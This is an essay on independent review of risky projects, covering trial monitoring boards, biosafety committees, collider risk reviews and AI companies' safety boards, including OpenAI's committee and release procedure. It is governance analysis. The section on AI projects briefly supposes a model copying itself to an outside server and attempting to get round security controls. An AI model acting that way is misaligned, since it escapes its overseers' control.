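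Early results need this extra caution partly because they come from few patients, so a few lucky outcomes can change them a lot. Investigators may also still be learning the procedures. Trials that stop early for benefit also tend to overestimate it, because they are disproportionately those in which chance made the drug look better. A simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* used a treatment with a true effect of 0.35 on a standard scale and allowed up to ten looks at the data under Pocock's rule. The trials that found a significant benefit estimated the effect at 0.53 on average, about 50% too high.

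Some early results are strong enough to stop a trial anyway. In a trial of the drug AZT for preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies, an early analysis covered 363 of a planned 636 births. Thirteen babies in the AZT group had the virus, compared with 40 in the placebo group. The z-score was 4.03, above the O'Brien-Fleming limit even for the second of five looks, and the trial stopped enrolling early.

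Real boards can't always meet at even intervals. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this by treating the permitted false-alarm rate as a budget to spend over the course of the trial. For a total budget of 2.5%, counting only false findings of benefit, a common formula for the amount spent is

α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414 / √t)]

where t is the fraction of the planned information that has arrived and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that a trial will end after 200 deaths. If the board looks after 58 deaths, t is 0.29, the formula releases about 0.003% and the z-score must reach 4.00. A second look after 110 deaths brings the spending to 0.25% and lowers the limit to 2.81. At the end the limit is 1.97.

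These limits apply to stopping a trial because the treatment works. The FDA advises that boards should usually require less proof to stop for harm, since every further patient may be at risk. Boards may still want precise evidence of a side effect if the drug also seems to be saving lives. To get that evidence, they may let a trial continue after its benefit has crossed the limit. If they stop a trial for benefit before it crosses the limit, the calculated false-alarm rate no longer holds.

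Writing the rules in advance also protects the board from suspicion. If members chose a threshold after seeing the results, outsiders couldn't tell whether they did so to suit the sponsor or out of sympathy for patients who seemed to be missing out on a cure.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, on the reasonable assumption that this would save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a trial in 1987 to test this, and planned to enroll about 4,400 patients.

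Patients first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. If a drug suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats, the investigators randomly assigned that patient to the same drug or a placebo. The main comparison therefore included only patients for whom a drug had appeared to work.

At the board's first review of results, in September 1988, the report identified the groups only by code. Few patients had died, and the members chose not to find out which group was which. When they did find out, in April 1989, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos. The difference had passed the limit for harm in the trial's plan. The board recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute agreed. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

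Individual doctors could hardly have noticed this, because heart patients die with or without treatment and the deaths were scattered across many hospitals. The board did well to act after an average follow-up of ten months, but its 1988 decision looks doubtful in hindsight. If the members had known which treatment each group was receiving, as the FDA now recommends, they would have seen the direction of the results earlier.

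The board let the moricizine part of the trial continue because it had no comparable evidence against that drug. In 1991 it recommended stopping that part too, after 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest during the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo.

### AstraZeneca and its board, 2021

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic disease in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure was based on 141 cases and data up to mid-February. The trial's data monitoring board had seen more recent data, which put the effectiveness between 69% and 74%.

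The board complained that night to the company and to two government agencies that the announcement had used outdated information. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had convened the board, made the complaint public within hours. On 25 March AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis of 190 cases, in which the vaccine was 76% effective.

The correction was small, and the new figure was above the board's range. No patient was in danger. But the company had bypassed its board by publicising favourable results when the board knew of less favourable ones. It had to produce the fuller figures within three days because the board could complain to someone else. A board that answered only to the company would have had to break its confidentiality agreement or keep quiet.

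### Accumulating data in an AI project

An AI company also produces data that a board could follow. Incident logs would record what went wrong and how often. The company could save copies of the model at intervals during training, called checkpoints, and test them for dangerous abilities. Once its own staff began using the model, deployment records would show what it had done on the company's computers and when people had to intervene. Someone outside the development team could compile all this from the original logs, as the independent statistician does for a trial.

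Developers could not stay blind to these results as a drug's sponsor does, because they need to know how the model behaves to build it. A board could still keep some of its tests secret so that nobody could train the model to pass them. It would also be freer than a trial board to suggest changes. The FDA discourages trial boards from redesigning a trial after seeing the results because this could bias the final comparison, but that is a much smaller concern if the aim is to make a model safe.

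For short trials, the FDA suggests planned pauses so that a board can review the data before more patients enrol, and the 2024 draft mentions pauses before doctors raise the dose. A company could pause training after a fixed amount of computation and wait for the board's review. The FDA notes that some sponsors now use a single board for a drug's whole development programme. That would suit a company that trains one model after another, since members could compare each model with earlier ones.

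Repeated testing would cause the same statistical problem, but the more dangerous error would be wrongly concluding that a model is safe. Suppose a test catches an unsafe model 95% of the time. If the company does five independent runs and reports only the best result, an unsafe model has a 23% chance of passing. The board would need to decide beforehand how many runs to do and how to combine them. It also couldn't simply pool results from different checkpoints, as a trial pools results from its patients, because the model changes between checkpoints. The risk thresholds in AI companies' policies are only part of a stopping rule unless someone has also decided how much evidence is enough.

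Most AI projects have no control group, but a board can sometimes do without one, even in medicine. RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance* reports that AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, complained that the FDA's draft overlooked trials without control arms and trials that use historical data for comparison. An AI board could use the previous model as a historical control, though users and their tasks may have changed since. For common harms, the company could give the new model to a random selection of users and compare them with the rest. Some events need no comparison. A doctor who sees acute liver failure in a trial has good reason to suspect the drug immediately, and a board would not need to know the usual rate if it learned that a model had copied itself to an outside server.

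Trial boards can count deaths, but AI projects have no agreed endpoint of that kind, and a board should not wait for a catastrophe to measure the risk of one. It would have to count something milder that seems to predict catastrophe, such as attempts to get round security controls. In the heart trial, however, extra heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, yet patients on the drugs died more often. Training that reduces bad behaviour in tests might similarly leave a model no safer.

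The amount of data can also mislead. One patient's heart attack has almost no bearing on another's, so 1,000 patients provide 1,000 nearly independent pieces of evidence, whereas copies of an AI model all share the same flaws. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of observations and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 runs of a model provide about as much information on its average failure rate as 20 independent runs. Millions of trouble-free conversations may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than they seem, particularly if a flaw appears only in situations that none of those users created.

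A trial drug's side effects are limited to the people who take it, and they have usually agreed to take part. If the board recommends stopping, doctors can end their exposure by taking them off the drug. Because the number of people at risk is limited, the board can wait for a difference in deaths to become clear. A dangerous AI model could harm people who have never heard of the project, and halting its training would not retrieve a copy that someone had already stolen or released. An AI board that waited for comparable proof might get it too late for stopping to help.

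## Scientists reviewing the risks of their own research

Genetic engineers and particle physicists have mostly judged for themselves whether their experiments might cause a disaster, whereas a data monitoring board reviews a clinical trial's results without the investigators present. Both fields are therefore test cases for review led by insiders. Neither has had a catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence that the reviewers did their job, because harmless experiments turn out well even if they are reviewed badly.

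### Asilomar and the national committee

The scientists doing recombinant DNA research raised the alarm about it themselves. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured in Sicily on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg recalled in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that about 80 people then sat up until midnight discussing the hazards over beer.

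In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria kinds of resistance they lacked, and attaching genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for an advisory committee. The agency created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October, on the 7th according to NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*.

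The Asilomar conference followed in 1975. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), most of the participants were senior scientists, with a few lawyers and public officials, although some people had wanted laboratory technicians, custodians and other members of the public to attend. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter instead of attending, and accused the molecular biologists of making a decision that belonged to the public.

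In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the RAC's work. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that they are a condition of funding and do not have the force of a regulation. Still, an institution that takes federal money for this research must follow them even in its privately funded experiments. For a university that depends on grants, this comes close to needing a licence. A company that takes no federal money can usually ignore the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed moving oversight from the NIH to an independent commission, but the major scientific organisations helped defeat his bill.

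At first only scientists sat on the RAC. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH, ordered it to add members of the public, who came to fill about a third of its 25 seats. Berg and several others protested because they feared that lay members would not understand the science, according to the National Library of Medicine. With lay members on the committee, the NIH still relaxed its rules as the evidence improved. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. Many researchers using the strain now had only to notify a local committee instead of sending the NIH details of their work, the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported.

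By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and the RAC was looking for new work. It had handed over most of its laboratory work within a few years, and safety then depended on the local committees. The RAC took up gene therapy, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts, and reviewed its first proposal in 1989. From 1995 the NIH and the Food and Drug Administration decided together which proposals the RAC should review, and from 2016 local boards helped decide, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. In 2019 the NIH ended the RAC's case-by-case reviews, renamed the committee and broadened its role.

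### Local committees and their missing minutes

Every institution under the guidelines must have an institutional biosafety committee. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the institution appoints at least five members, at least two of whom must come from outside it and represent the local community. Researchers need the committee's approval for any experiment the guidelines don't exempt, so the committee can block an experiment. It can also require stricter containment or suspend an approval.

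Committees seldom used that power. In May 1987 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 registered committees, and 261 replied. In GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), 93% of the public-sector chairs who answered the question said their committees rarely or never denied approval. The low refusal rate would be less concerning if committees had improved proposals before approving them, but 81% approved most without changes.

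A quarter of the public-sector committees had held no full meetings on recombinant DNA in two years. Some had little to review, since 13% had received no proposals in the past year. Of those that had met, 89% kept formal minutes of every meeting, and 85% had never had a member of the public attend. GAO called the field's safety record exemplary but did not credit the committees for it. Many scientists thought the work carried little risk anyway, and only about 16% of the research the guidelines covered in 1976 still needed a committee's approval.

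A committee also can't review an experiment it doesn't know about. More than a third of the public-sector chairs thought it at least somewhat likely that researchers were doing experiments that needed approval and not telling them. That summer Gary Strobel, a plant scientist at Montana State University, put genetically altered bacteria into 14 elm trees on campus to test a treatment for Dutch elm disease. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told him he needed the agency's permission first. He wrote to his biosafety committee almost four weeks after he started.

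Strobel told newspapers that his actions were civil disobedience, though he later admitted he had been wrong. The committee eventually decided that the EPA's rules applied but that the NIH guidelines probably did not, because the bacteria seemed to contain no recombinant DNA. The university's president reprimanded Strobel, who held its only endowed research chair, and the EPA made him find a co-sponsor for future applications. The committee's chairman, who had wanted a stronger penalty, thought others would now decide for themselves which experiments needed review.

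In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked nearly 400 biosafety committees for the minutes of their last two meetings. Field (2005), in *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny*, reported that only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes recording the review of an experiment. Tulane University, which was developing vaccines against anthrax and plague, had no minutes because its committee had worked by telephone and email. The biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii sent minutes of two meetings and later acknowledged that he had written them from memory to answer Hammond's request.

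A committee may have reviewed the work even if its minutes are missing. The Medical College of Wisconsin could produce approval letters for 222 projects. But an approval letter doesn't record who objected or why, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the committee had reviewed a project carefully. Surveys of hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010 suggest that many were careless. According to Undark, many of those that responded were failing to train their members or were approving projects without the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions admitted that they had no formal process for making sure that experiments reached the committee.

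The NIH could have enforced its own rules more strictly. Field noted that in about 30 years its biotechnology office had cut off funds only once, when a professor took a gene-therapy study abroad to avoid review. It did intervene at Virginia Tech in 2007, when it made the committee re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. But Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark in 2022 that the agency did not audit committees because that was not its role as a funder.

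Boston and Cambridge, in Massachusetts, have a stricter system. Each city has its own biosafety committee, independent of the universities, and requires local review even of research that gets no federal money. In Boston, the city's committee must approve all work in the two highest-security classes of laboratory. Boston University, which studies Ebola there, was already posting all its minutes online in 2022. The university's compliance chief doubted that the local rules made anyone safer and said the delays sometimes frustrated scientists. She may be right, but the city's committee gives residents someone outside the university to ask about the research.

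### Public minutes since 2025

An NIH notice now requires institutions to post the approved minutes of every biosafety committee meeting held since 1 June 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Outsiders no longer have to request them by fax. But the NIH does not prescribe how much detail minutes should contain, according to its *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*. Some institutions publish cautiously. For example, Mayo Clinic's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* page lists its minutes by date and describes each file as password-protected.

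In January 2026 the committee at Main Line Health (2026), a hospital group in Pennsylvania, agreed to identify people in its minutes only by initials. It also confirmed that its membership list was not on its public website, to make it harder for readers to match comments to members. The caution is understandable because scientists have received threats, but it prevents the public from checking whether a member had a stake in the project under review.

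The NIH proposed a broader reform in August 2026. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace the guidelines and cover all biological hazards, including unmodified natural germs. Each institution would have to give a written assurance of compliance, which the NIH would have to approve at least every four years. Committees would use a standard template for their minutes, and institutions would, as far as possible, publish an up-to-date list of members. A new national centre would independently analyse accidents and near misses. Committee members could not help review or approve projects in which they had a stake, but they could answer questions and count towards the quorum.

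The draft keeps the minimum at five members, including two from outside the institution, and the institution would still appoint all of them. The NIH would still be both the main funder of the research and the overseer of the committees. It set a comment deadline of 19 October 2026.

### Physicists and the collider scares

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might create a black hole. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek, while trying to reassure them, mentioned that the collider might instead produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks. If it were stable and negatively charged, it might attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into strange matter, and keep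 growing until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but the press took it up.

Brookhaven asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Wilczek himself, all of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale to write a report. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) concluded that known physical laws "firmly excluded" the scenarios and that there was no reason to delay.

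Much of the reassurance came from a comparison with cosmic rays. They have hit the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, often with more energy than any collider can give particles. The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it produced would fly off at high speed and probably pass through whatever it met. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the debris can be slow enough to stay.

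A separate team of theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, and new stars would sweep them up. If the strangelets were dangerous, those stars would explode, and astronomers would see more supernovas than they do. The team used the observed supernova rate to calculate a risk below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

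The CERN theorists who cleared RHIC were not quite insiders. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, its rival, so their conclusion is somewhat more credible. But CERN was planning its own heavy-ion experiments, and a finding that RHIC was dangerous would have put those in doubt too.

CERN later used much the same method for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). A group of physicists, mostly from its own theory department, wrote the 2008 safety report, and outside physicists on its scientific policy committee endorsed it. One of the group, Michelangelo Mangano, also wrote a long analysis of black holes with Steven Giddings of the University of California. They argued that a black hole from the collider would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have trapped similar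 ones made by cosmic rays. If black holes were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers still see.

Richard Posner, the judge who proposed a federal board for catastrophic risks, used the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider as a leading example in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He complained that particle physicists had judged an experiment in which their profession had a stake, and that nobody had compared its benefits with its expected cost. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. At an annual risk of one in ten million, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, and it isn't obvious that the physics was worth more.

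The physicist Adrian Kent argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) that the acceptable risk of a collider killing everyone on Earth might be as low as 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. If the risk is two in a billion a year and the collider runs for ten years, the expected number of deaths in a population of six billion is 120. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent wanted society to agree on a limit beforehand, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to assess the risk. Physicists are the right people to estimate the chance of a strangelet, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

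### When the argument itself may be wrong

Posner and Kent took the physicists' estimates more or less as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far anyone should believe such estimates. Suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. Then

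P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The total risk is the sum of two products. The first is the risk if the reviewers reasoned correctly, multiplied by the chance that they did. The second is the risk if they made a serious mistake, multiplied by the chance of such a mistake. The reviewers' report gives only the risk if their reasoning is correct, P(X|A).

Suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that its argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has one chance in 1,000 of happening. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.000000001 × 0.999, or almost one in a billion, to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.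 In the table, those two guesses stay the same and only the reported risk changes.

| Risk stated in the report | Actual risk, allowing for a flaw | Share of the risk that comes from a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 999,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million | Practically 100% |

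The last row has a real precedent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford about the LHC. Once the stated risk is far below one in a million, lowering it further hardly changes the total.

An estimate of one chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, although physicists may make fewer mistakes. The CERN theorists' analysis of strangelets needed about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about three in 1,000.

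The collider argument contained a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to them whether such disasters were rare or common. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit, so the flaw did no harm, though nobody could have known that when the collider started.

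The weak point in Ord and colleagues' case is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, because nobody knows how to estimate it. Suppose the world would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of a flaw. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument. A physicist could reply that a mistake in a proof that something is safe usually doesn't make it any less safe, and that 0.15% is a high estimate for an event with no known mechanism. The formula can't settle that dispute, but it identifies two numbers that reviewers ought to defend openly, the second of which involves judgements beyond theoretical physics.

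Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

A safety case for an AI model is open to the same kind of error, probably more so, because machine learning has no theory as well tested as particle physics. But the correction matters only when the stated risk is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are much higher, and someone who already puts the risk at 5% has reason to worry without the formula.

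The formula also gives a way to estimate the value of a second reviewer. Suppose that another team makes a separate argument, also with one chance in 1,000 of a flaw, and that the chance of disaster when both arguments are flawed is still one in 1,000. If the two teams' mistakes are unrelated, both arguments fail once in a million times, and the risk from error falls from one in a million to one in a billion. If the second team has the same training and would repeat half of the first team's mistakes, both fail once in 2,000 times, and the risk falls only to one in two million. A second reviewer's independence can therefore matter far more than a little extra skill. Giddings and Mangano's three arguments are better than one for the same reason, though they would help more if different people had made them.

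### The argument against insiders, and the replies

The case against insider-led review rests on four claims:

- Insiders gain if the work goes ahead.
- They share the same training, so they miss the same mistakes.
- Those who object risk their standing among colleagues.
- Outsiders cannot check what they decide.

If all four are true, a group of insiders will tend to approve its own work, make errors its members can't see, and leave nobody else able to correct them.

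**Scientists gain if their work goes ahead.** Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, an essay from the recombinant DNA debate, lists what a scientist can gain from exploiting a discovery quickly: publications, appointments, the esteem of colleagues and eventually a way into business and government. These rewards can influence a scientist's judgment without a bribe or even a conscious motive. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who sat on Rutgers University's biosafety committee for 20 years, told Undark that the conflict of interest was built into the system, because the institution that does the research also judges it.

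Outsiders have interests too. A rival laboratory may benefit from delay, a campaigner needs something to oppose, and a professional evaluator wants the next contract. Insiders can also have an interest in safety, because a germ that escapes in a laboratory will usually infect the staff first. So there is no neutral group to appoint. Conflicting interests can partly check one another, but on most local biosafety committees nearly all the members' interests favoured approval.

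**Scientists from the same field miss the same mistakes.** In GAO's 1987 survey, 116 committee chairs thought it important to have an ecologist among the members from their own institution, because researchers were starting to release altered organisms outdoors, but only one committee had one. Physicists can also miss mistakes together, even when they are trying hard to get the answer right. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

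The best defence of self-review is that only insiders understand the work. Berg was right that most laymen could not have followed the RAC's technical discussions, and no layman would have noticed that collider debris moves more slowly than debris from cosmic rays. Even finding the flaw in the survival argument took a physicist and a philosopher who specialised in that kind of reasoning. These examples are strong reasons to have insiders on a board but weak reasons to have nobody else, since the most useful critics came from a neighbouring field. The Brookhaven review might have been better if a risk analyst and a statistician had joined the four physicists.

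**Scientists who review their colleagues' work risk their standing.** Zach Adelman became chairman of Virginia Tech's biosafety committee while he was seeking tenure, which requires the approval of senior colleagues. He sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work wasn't good enough, and the conversations could turn confrontational. He became convinced that such committees can work if the university supports them. A less determined chairman, though, could easily have overlooked some problems.

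However, insiders are often the first to warn of a risk. Berg and his colleagues asked for a moratorium on their own experiments before any regulator did. Wilczek described the strangelet scenario, though he thought it implausible. In January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets warned that cold weather might make the *Challenger* unsafe to launch. Managers dismissed the warning, and the shuttle broke apart with seven people aboard.

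Berg was already eminent when he raised the alarm, and he did it once, alongside other prominent scientists. A board member may have to object every few months, often alone and about a colleague's project. The *Challenger* engineers spoke up, but the people who wanted to launch could overrule them. Insiders' warnings are too valuable to lose, so employees should be able to take them to a board that doesn't answer to the project's managers.

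The claim that nobody else can check insiders' reviews is true of the biosafety committees that couldn't produce minutes, but much less true of the colliders. Brookhaven published its review, which is why Kent could attack its reasoning. Publication helps, as defenders of insiders can argue, but only if somebody competent reads the review and the work can still stop if they find a problem. Tegmark and Bostrom found one five years too late to affect the decision to start. An AI company also has trade secrets and security-sensitive details that it can't publish, so people the company didn't choose would have to do some of the checking in private.

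Together, the replies refute the idea that a board should exclude insiders, but they do not justify letting insiders review a dangerous project alone. Insiders have to explain the work and should help assess it. Outsiders must also take part in deciding how much risk other people must bear.

### Three partial repairs

Including outside members is the oldest remedy, and biosafety committees used it for decades. In 1987, about 70% of chairs said their outside members promoted impartial review of colleagues' proposals, and 76% would have kept them even if no rule required it. Chairs may judge their own committees too favorably, but an Undark reporter later saw the arrangement work at Columbia University, where a community member asked whether a laboratory had adequate procedures to stop two dangerous coronaviruses from mixing.

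That member had experience in clinical research. GAO found that most outside members came from genetic engineering, so many committees had met the rule by appointing nearby specialists in the same field. Lay members depend on the specialists to explain the work, but only 26% of public-sector committees required researchers to write their proposals in terms that a non-technical member could understand. That rule would be easy to impose on an AI company. Even so, two outsiders on a committee of five cannot outvote the other three, and the public will not know that they dissented unless the committee publishes its minutes.

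A paid adversarial reviewer is hired to find flaws in the safety argument. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommends having one team make the case for safety and another look for flaws, and Ord and colleagues suggest repeated rounds of criticism between two such teams. Making criticism part of the job eases the reviewer's fear of giving offence. It also counteracts the tendency of people who expect a safe result to stop checking once they reach one.

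However, a project that pays its own critic can choose a lenient one, and the same problem arises when AI companies pay their evaluators. A critic may also exaggerate a trivial flaw to earn the fee, so a third party has to judge between the two teams. Critics also can't find what nobody in their field knows. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because he didn't know that radioactive decay heats rock, and a hostile reviewer of his time could have checked all his arithmetic without noticing the missing heat source.

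Cooling-off periods require people to wait, perhaps for a year or two, between working for a project and reviewing it, or between reviewing it and taking a job there. They make it harder for a company to reward a lenient reviewer with a job, and they give a former employee time to sell shares and lose touch with old colleagues. They would have made little difference to the collider reviews, because the reviewers' careers depended on particle physics as a whole and would still have depended on it after the wait. They also reduce the number of available experts. This is a bigger problem in AI than in nuclear engineering, because someone who has spent two years away from a leading AI company will have missed several generations of models.

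## Boards that AI companies set up themselves

AI companies can usually train and release a model without anyone's permission, so the companies themselves designed most of the boards that review their work. Some early boards were panels of outsiders who could only advise, and two of these ended badly.

### Google's council and Axon's board

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight members, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

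The fault was in how Google selected the members. It picked everyone itself and published a finished list, so people could object only in public. A formation committee like the one Schuett and colleagues favour would probably have heard the complaints earlier, though it would still have had to decide whether the council needed a prominent conservative. Nobody found out whether Google would have taken the council's advice.

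The police supplier Axon did better at first. In 2019 its ethics board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon then announced it would develop such drones for schools. It had not consulted the board about this plan, and nine of the eleven members resigned, as Schuett and colleagues recount.

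Axon had no duty to consult the board before announcing a product, and the board had no power to stop one. A duty to consult would have been a small burden on the company, but it might not have been enough, since the members had already opposed a milder version of the idea. Their most effective step was to resign, which they could do only once. Axon suspended the drone project at about the same time. By the end of 2022 the company had a new advisory council, which comments on a limited number of products.

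Other companies kept the review in-house. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has an Institutional Review Committee that played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, assigned the review to members of its board of directors.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as one of the members, so at first it could hardly act as a check on him. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended that it become an independent committee of the board. Peters, a reporter for The Verge, listed four members that September:

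- Zico Kolter, the chair, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University;
- Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora;
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency;
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

Kolter was still leading a committee of four in November 2025, according to an Associated Press interview in Fortune (2025). He said its work ranged from catastrophic threats to everyday safety problems in widely used AI systems. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

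Kolter is the only machine learning researcher among the four. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its most capable released model, includes tests that OpenAI ran with Gray Swan. If Kolter still has a stake in Gray Swan and OpenAI pays for such work, he has the kind of financial tie that the FDA discourages on trial monitoring boards. But a committee that reviews these models needs someone with his expertise in finding their weaknesses.

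The committee's legal position became firmer in October 2025. OpenAI had begun as a charity and wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the plan in court, agreed not to oppose it if OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

One condition was that the committee would stay on the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. According to the Delaware attorney general's statement, the committee may oversee and review the development of OpenAI's technology and stop the release of a new product (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders, when they deal with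 safety and security. The same rule applies to the committee's decisions.

The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, but many of the same people can sit on both boards. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year. That would still allow the other three committee members to be directors of the company whose products they may have to stop. The rule about considering only the mission is meant to address this conflict, but it is hard to prove what a director considered.

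### The advisory group below it

Another body, the Safety Advisory Group, does most of the reviewing. Its members are senior people from different parts of the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group's procedure and covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy has two risk thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well.

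A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the group a report on the model's capabilities.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper investigation.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose something stronger.
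4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand further reports, and the board of directors can reverse it.

OpenAI's review group is led by insiders and can only advise. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members and chair, and members serve for a year at a time. OpenAI specifies that its leaders can decide without the group, so that the group cannot hold up a release by failing to reach a view. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

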